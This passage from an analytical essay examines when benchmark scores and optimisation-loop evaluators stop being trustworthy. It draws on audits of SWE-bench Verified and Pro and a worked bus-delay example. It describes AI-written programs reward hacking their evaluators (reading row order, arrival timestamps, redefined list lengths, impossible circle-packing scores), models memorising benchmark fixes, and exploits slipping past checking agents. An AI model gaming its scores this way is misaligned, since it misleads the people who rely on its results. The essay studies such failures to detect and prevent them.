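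When new exploits of the same kind keep appearing after repairs, it suggests that there are more nobody has found. Three answer leaks in a row, for example, suggest that the evaluator doesn't protect its answers and that a fourth leak is likely, whereas finding an unrelated bug after a fix is ordinary maintenance. Repeated leaks are enough reason to stop optimising the score, even if the team has closed every known one. There is no fixed number of repairs after which to stop, and if one check closes off a whole class of exploits, the team can reasonably start counting again.

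The last criterion applies when plausible scoring choices reverse a conclusion, as they did in the comparison between METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and the one for Claude Mythos Preview. A reversal is enough reason to withdraw that conclusion, but others drawn from the same scores may stand. The scoring choices must have been defensible before the results were known, because almost any conclusion would fail under a strange enough scoring rule.

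| Observation | What it justifies on its own | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the cause of an odd score | Holding back that score and candidate | Suspend use until someone finds the cause |
| The score stays high without the claimed property | Rejecting the claim | Narrow the claim, or retire the metric if no useful claim is left |
| Gains don't appear in an independent measure | Limiting the claim to the tested conditions | Narrow the claim |
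| Repairs lead to new exploits of the same kind | Ending optimisation against the score | Suspend use, and retire the metric if no repair closes the whole class |
| Plausible scoring choices reverse a conclusion | Withdrawing that conclusion | Narrow the claim to what holds under every plausible choice |

Correcting the score is the right response when the investigation finds a local fault and the repair removes the reason for doubt, as in the FrontierMath revision. Narrowing the claim leaves the score unchanged but changes what people say it shows. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers often treat benchmarks such as ImageNet as measures of general ability, which a finite set of specific tasks can't measure, though it doesn't deny that such benchmarks are useful. Suspending a metric is temporary, so the suspension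 needs a stated condition for ending. Retiring a metric permanently ends a particular use of it.

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) had already proposed seven reasons for withdrawing a benchmark, wholly or in part, in *Deprecating Benchmarks*. These include memorised answers, labelling errors, tasks that no longer matter and saturation, where scores are too close to the maximum to separate models. They set no thresholds and compare their list to case law. Their list describes faults a benchmark may have, whereas the five criteria here describe what a team can observe while using a score. Saturation is not among the five because a score near the maximum can be accurate, even if it no longer helps much in choosing between models.

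### From first alarm to decision

Suppose a bus operator uses an optimisation loop to write a program that predicts how late each bus will be. The evaluator holds records of 400 past trips, including the traffic and weather before each departure. The score is the share of trips whose delay the program predicts to within two minutes. The operator's existing program scores 60%, and by round 60 the loop has reached 71%. In round 61 the score jumps to 92%. Nobody notices until the next morning, when the loop is at round 80.

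With 400 trips, a score around 80% has a standard error of 2 points, so luck can't explain a 21-point jump. The team stops all promotions and sets aside the round-61 program and the 19 written since, all of which built on it. The team then shuffles the traffic and weather data between trips. The round-60 program's score falls from 71% to 56%, but the round-61 program's score stays at 92%, so the round-61 program can't be predicting delays from traffic and weather.

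An audit shows that the file lists the trips in order of delay and that the program uses the row number. The team randomises the order and rescores every stored program. The round-61 program's score drops to 57%, while the scores of all programs up to round 60 stay the same. So far this looks like a scoring anomaly.

The team also tests the existing program and the round-60 program on 400 new trips, with both making their predictions before the buses leave. The existing program scores 60% and the round-60 program scores 69%. If the two programs' errors are unrelated, the 9-point gain has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so there is good evidence of a real improvement. The team resumes the loop from round 60.

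Twenty rounds later, a program scores 90% by reading the time the operator saved each record, which was after the bus arrived. The team deletes that column. Soon another program reaches 89% by using the fuel burned during the trip. Each repair blocked the known exploit, but all three exploits worked because the file was compiled after the trips ended. The team therefore suspends the score, builds a new evaluator that supplies only data saved before departure, and retires the old one.

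The team can keep the round-60 program because the evidence for it now comes from the 400 new trips. It also beats the existing program when the team changes the two-minute limit to one minute or five. The team can claim that it was about 9 points better on those trips. If all the trips were in June, the team shouldn't promise the same improvement in winter.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

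SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs from 12 public Python projects. The model receives the code as it was before the fix and a description of the bug, and passes if its change satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, partly because some tests rejected correct fixes.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

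Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gave the function another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

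The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty. Tests that reject correct fixes are probably less common among the other 362, since o3 passed those reliably. But choosing problems this way was likely to miss tests that accept bad fixes, since those would also have let o3 pass. Such tests do seem to exist. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them.

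An earlier estimate was much lower. In the Epoch AI report *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) looked at 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 invalid and estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives that estimate, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed" without explaining why.

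If faulty tests had been the only flaw, a correction such as dropping the 82 problems might have been enough. Exposure during training was harder to repair, because the bugs and their fixes are public and developers train models on public code. To see what three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question them for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID.

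Exposure also makes the faulty tests worse, because a test that requires an unstated function name fails a good programmer who has never seen the fix but passes a model that has memorised it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On a 500-problem benchmark, 31 problems make up 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. Some of those solutions may have been good guesses, but in one case the model's reasoning included the software version that introduced a parameter the tests required.

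OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The criterion about repairs supports this decision best, because Verified was already a repair and still had tests that rejected correct fixes. Retesting models on a corrected version wouldn't remove what they had learned in training. Epoch cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history, but these steps don't remove that knowledge either.

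The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's broader claim that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect real improvements in software development. OpenAI did not compare those gains with gains on an independent measure or estimate how many points exposure added to scores. It also chose the problems, ran the reviews and selected the published examples of memorisation, while competing with the developers of two of the models it questioned. Neither Epoch's estimate nor METR's review involved re-examining OpenAI's judgements on the 138 problems.

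### The replacement fails too

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, as a replacement. It then audited the 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. The estimate of about 30% lies between those two results.

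| Audit | Problems examined | Judged faulty | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, Verified | 40 that five leading systems all failed | 14 | 5–10% (estimate) |
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently | 82 | At least 16.4% |
| OpenAI, Pro, agents and a researcher | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, Pro, engineers | The same 286 | 249 | 34.1% |

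Nobody at OpenAI examined the other 445 tasks in depth, so the estimate leaves out any faults that the filter missed. The two reviews also weren't fully independent, because the engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the entire set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is higher, but it also includes tasks with tests that were too lenient. The separate audit was one person's work, so it gives only modest support.

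A model can pass a "broken" task. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or 105 if the engineers were right. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes, and models may have remembered or copied other solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

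This time OpenAI withdrew its endorsement and advised developers to examine results carefully, but it did not tell them to stop reporting the score. This is closer to suspending the metric than retiring it, and was reasonable because OpenAI had found less evidence of memorisation in Pro. But the same kind of faults had now persisted through two attempts at replacement. That is a good reason to doubt any further benchmark that takes its tests directly from old code changes, since those tests were written to check one particular fix. OpenAI now hopes for benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch.

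### What renewing a test set can achieve

A fixed test set can lose value even if it has no errors or leaked answers, because developers may focus on the kinds of task it contains. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models this as a game between a developer and an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set, the developer has no incentive to improve at anything else, and the paper proves that no fixed set can guarantee the best result for society.

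Choosing the test tasks at random and keeping the choice secret helps, because the developer then has to prepare for anything it thinks might come up. But each published result reveals something about what the evaluator tends to test. If the developer knows every task that matters and at first expects each to appear in proportion to its importance, the loss to society is at most

4w · m / (m + M),

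where w is the largest difference that any two models can have on one task, m is the number of tasks revealed so far and M is the number that matter. The loss can't exceed w anyway, so the formula guarantees nothing once m reaches a third of M. With 400 tasks that matter and four revealed each week, that takes about 33 weeks. Revealing fewer tasks slows the loss of secrecy, but makes each week's score noisier.

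Renewing a test can restore much of its lost value if the new version covers abilities the old one neglected. New questions of the same kinds don't change the developer's incentive. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. The tasks drew on eight skills, and the evaluator initially knew how to test four of them. Without correction, the developer's training drifted away from what society needed. When the evaluator kept finding and filling gaps in the test, the drift peaked and then shrank. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated the test, which Truong and colleagues consider the default for many benchmarks.

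These results depend on an evaluator that can discover what it has been missing, for example from users' complaints, and on assumptions about developers' beliefs that are hard to check. Renewal is also slow in practice. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. The theory covers companies that train models, not optimisation loops, although a loop is similarly not rewarded for improving anything its score leaves out.

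### Stopping a loop that is still running

The team should stop promoting candidates as soon as a score looks wrong, because the optimisation loop may build on a suspect candidate in the next round. Experts can argue about a published benchmark for months, but here there is less time for debate. A delay from a false alarm is less harmful than a missed exploit, which can misdirect the rest of the search.

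It should then isolate the candidate and its descendants. In systems that show the language model several earlier programs or keep notes, the descendants include every program the model wrote after seeing the suspect one and every note based on its score. Setting this material aside is better than deleting it, because some descendants may be sound and an audit may need the rest.

Next the team should recheck earlier winners, since the exploit may have begun before anyone noticed it. If every program after the first one with the exploit inherited it, the team can find that first program by testing the middle of the sequence and repeatedly halving the range. For 64 successive winners, this would take six tests. Rechecking all of them is safer, because an exploit can disappear and return.

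The loop can then resume from the last winner that passes the repaired evaluator, along with the archive and notes from that time, but only if the team saved them. The team will still have seen earlier scores on the same test items, and anything it learned from them can still influence the search.

This order follows from how exploits spread. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested one part of it, keeping suspect candidates from becoming parents, with a system called Vesper. Coding agents tried to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. After the evaluator scored a program, a separate agent read the code and decided whether it solved the problem or exploited the scoring. Programs that failed this check could not become parents.

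With GPT-5.2-Codex writing the programs, the checking agent rejected about 8% of them in one setting and 17% in another. Without the checking agent, some programs scored over 10 billion. Such a score is impossible because the areas of the 26 circles can add up to at most 1, so the sum of their radii, which is the score, can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88.

It is less clear whether checking helped the search. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that it improved the results for this model, but in their results table the best score is 2.63599 with or without checking in one setting, and slightly lower with checking in the other. Each setting had only two runs. The unchecked results also exclude scores above 3, which the researchers removed afterwards. A limit of 3 inside the evaluator might have worked as well here, although it would miss exploits with believable scores.

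They also don't report how often the checking agent was wrong. Suppose a search produces 26 exploits and the checker has a 90% chance of catching each one. If its mistakes are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one exploit gets through, and one may be enough to take over the search.

Google's advice to AlphaEvolve users relies more on fixed rules. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends keeping the scoring code in a file that the language model can't see, rejecting changes outside the editable section, running each program twice on the same input, and distrusting programs that finish in microseconds. The rule about the editable section would have stopped CacheCraft's second incident. Google also advises users to validate winners on held-out data after the experiment, but that is too late to protect the search.

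A run needs monitoring even when precautions were taken beforehand. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. Before each search began, a critique agent checked the setup for known kinds of reward hacking. It caught common ones, but exploits still appeared often. One program invented a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. The study doesn't count the exploits or compare results with and without the agent, so it can't show how many the agent prevented.

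The mathematicians usually dealt with this by starting a short exploratory run, watching it, and restarting with a revised setup. They soon had dozens of similar experiments. Some found it hard to tell them apart or restore an earlier version, which is a problem because a team needs to know which version was last sound to resume safely.

### Can the system make this decision itself?

An optimising system can do much of the work of deciding when to stop. It can compare scores with physical limits, run held-out tests and pause when a result looks odd, and letting it pause is fairly safe.

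Letting the checker decide that a score is sound is riskier. If a candidate needs the checker's approval to become a parent, the loop selects for programs that the checker approves, including any that mislead it. The checker is then part of the evaluator and needs its own tests. Using a separate agent such as Vesper's is probably better than asking a model to judge its own search, which made reward hacking more common in one of the workshop study's experiments. But separate models can still miss the same problems, as the two judges of the biology agents did.

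Some decisions also depend on what people want. A system can't work out by checking whether a kernel has to handle three tables or only two, unless somebody has specified it. One of the mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study described the difficulty as finding out "how you actually specify the objective". A system can propose a new target or evaluator, but if it can also approve the change, it can make its score meaningless without exploiting anything. A person, or a process that the loop can't influence, should therefore approve any change to the evaluator and any decision to resume after a serious alarm.

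### Three objections

Every metric is imperfect, but the five criteria don't rule out every metric, because they test whether an error undermines a particular claim. Most of them lead to a narrower claim rather than to dropping the metric. For example, a kernel benchmark that omits negative numbers can still support a claim about positive ones. Dropping a metric also has a drawback, because if the only alternative is personal impression, a flawed score with a known error may be the better guide.

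Another objection is that critics can discard inconvenient scores after seeing them, even when every fault they report is real. Suppose two equally good models each have five undeserved passes and five undeserved failures on a 100-item test. If a critic checks only one model's passes and corrects the undeserved ones, that model falls 5 points behind. A fair audit has to check passes and failures in the same way for every model.

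San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI companies have little reason to abandon a bad benchmark that makes their models look good. They recommend planning for withdrawal when creating a benchmark, publishing the reasons for any withdrawal, and letting developers appeal to independent experts. Writing the criteria down before the results arrive makes it easier to spot when they are applied selectively, but can't entirely prevent this, since people still have to judge whether two exploits are of the same kind.

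The third objection is that rankings may remain reliable when the scores themselves do not, as happened when Recht's team retested image-recognition models. An optimisation loop or a buyer may need only the ranking. The history of benchmarks gives this objection some support. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. One plausible reason is that researchers mostly used them to choose between methods, which requires only a correct ranking.

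That reason doesn't hold for every ranking. Hardt also co-wrote a 2024 paper, cited by Truong and colleagues, whose title states that training on the test task "confounds evaluation". If one developer prepares its model for a benchmark's kind of task and another doesn't, the first may rank higher without being better at anything else. On SWE-bench Verified, exposure could distort the order in the same way if some models remember more of the fixes than others. Ranking the models on the 418 problems in which OpenAI didn't find a fault would remove the known bad tests, but not the effect of memory. A team that wants to rely on the order should check that it also holds on bugs reported after the models' training ended.
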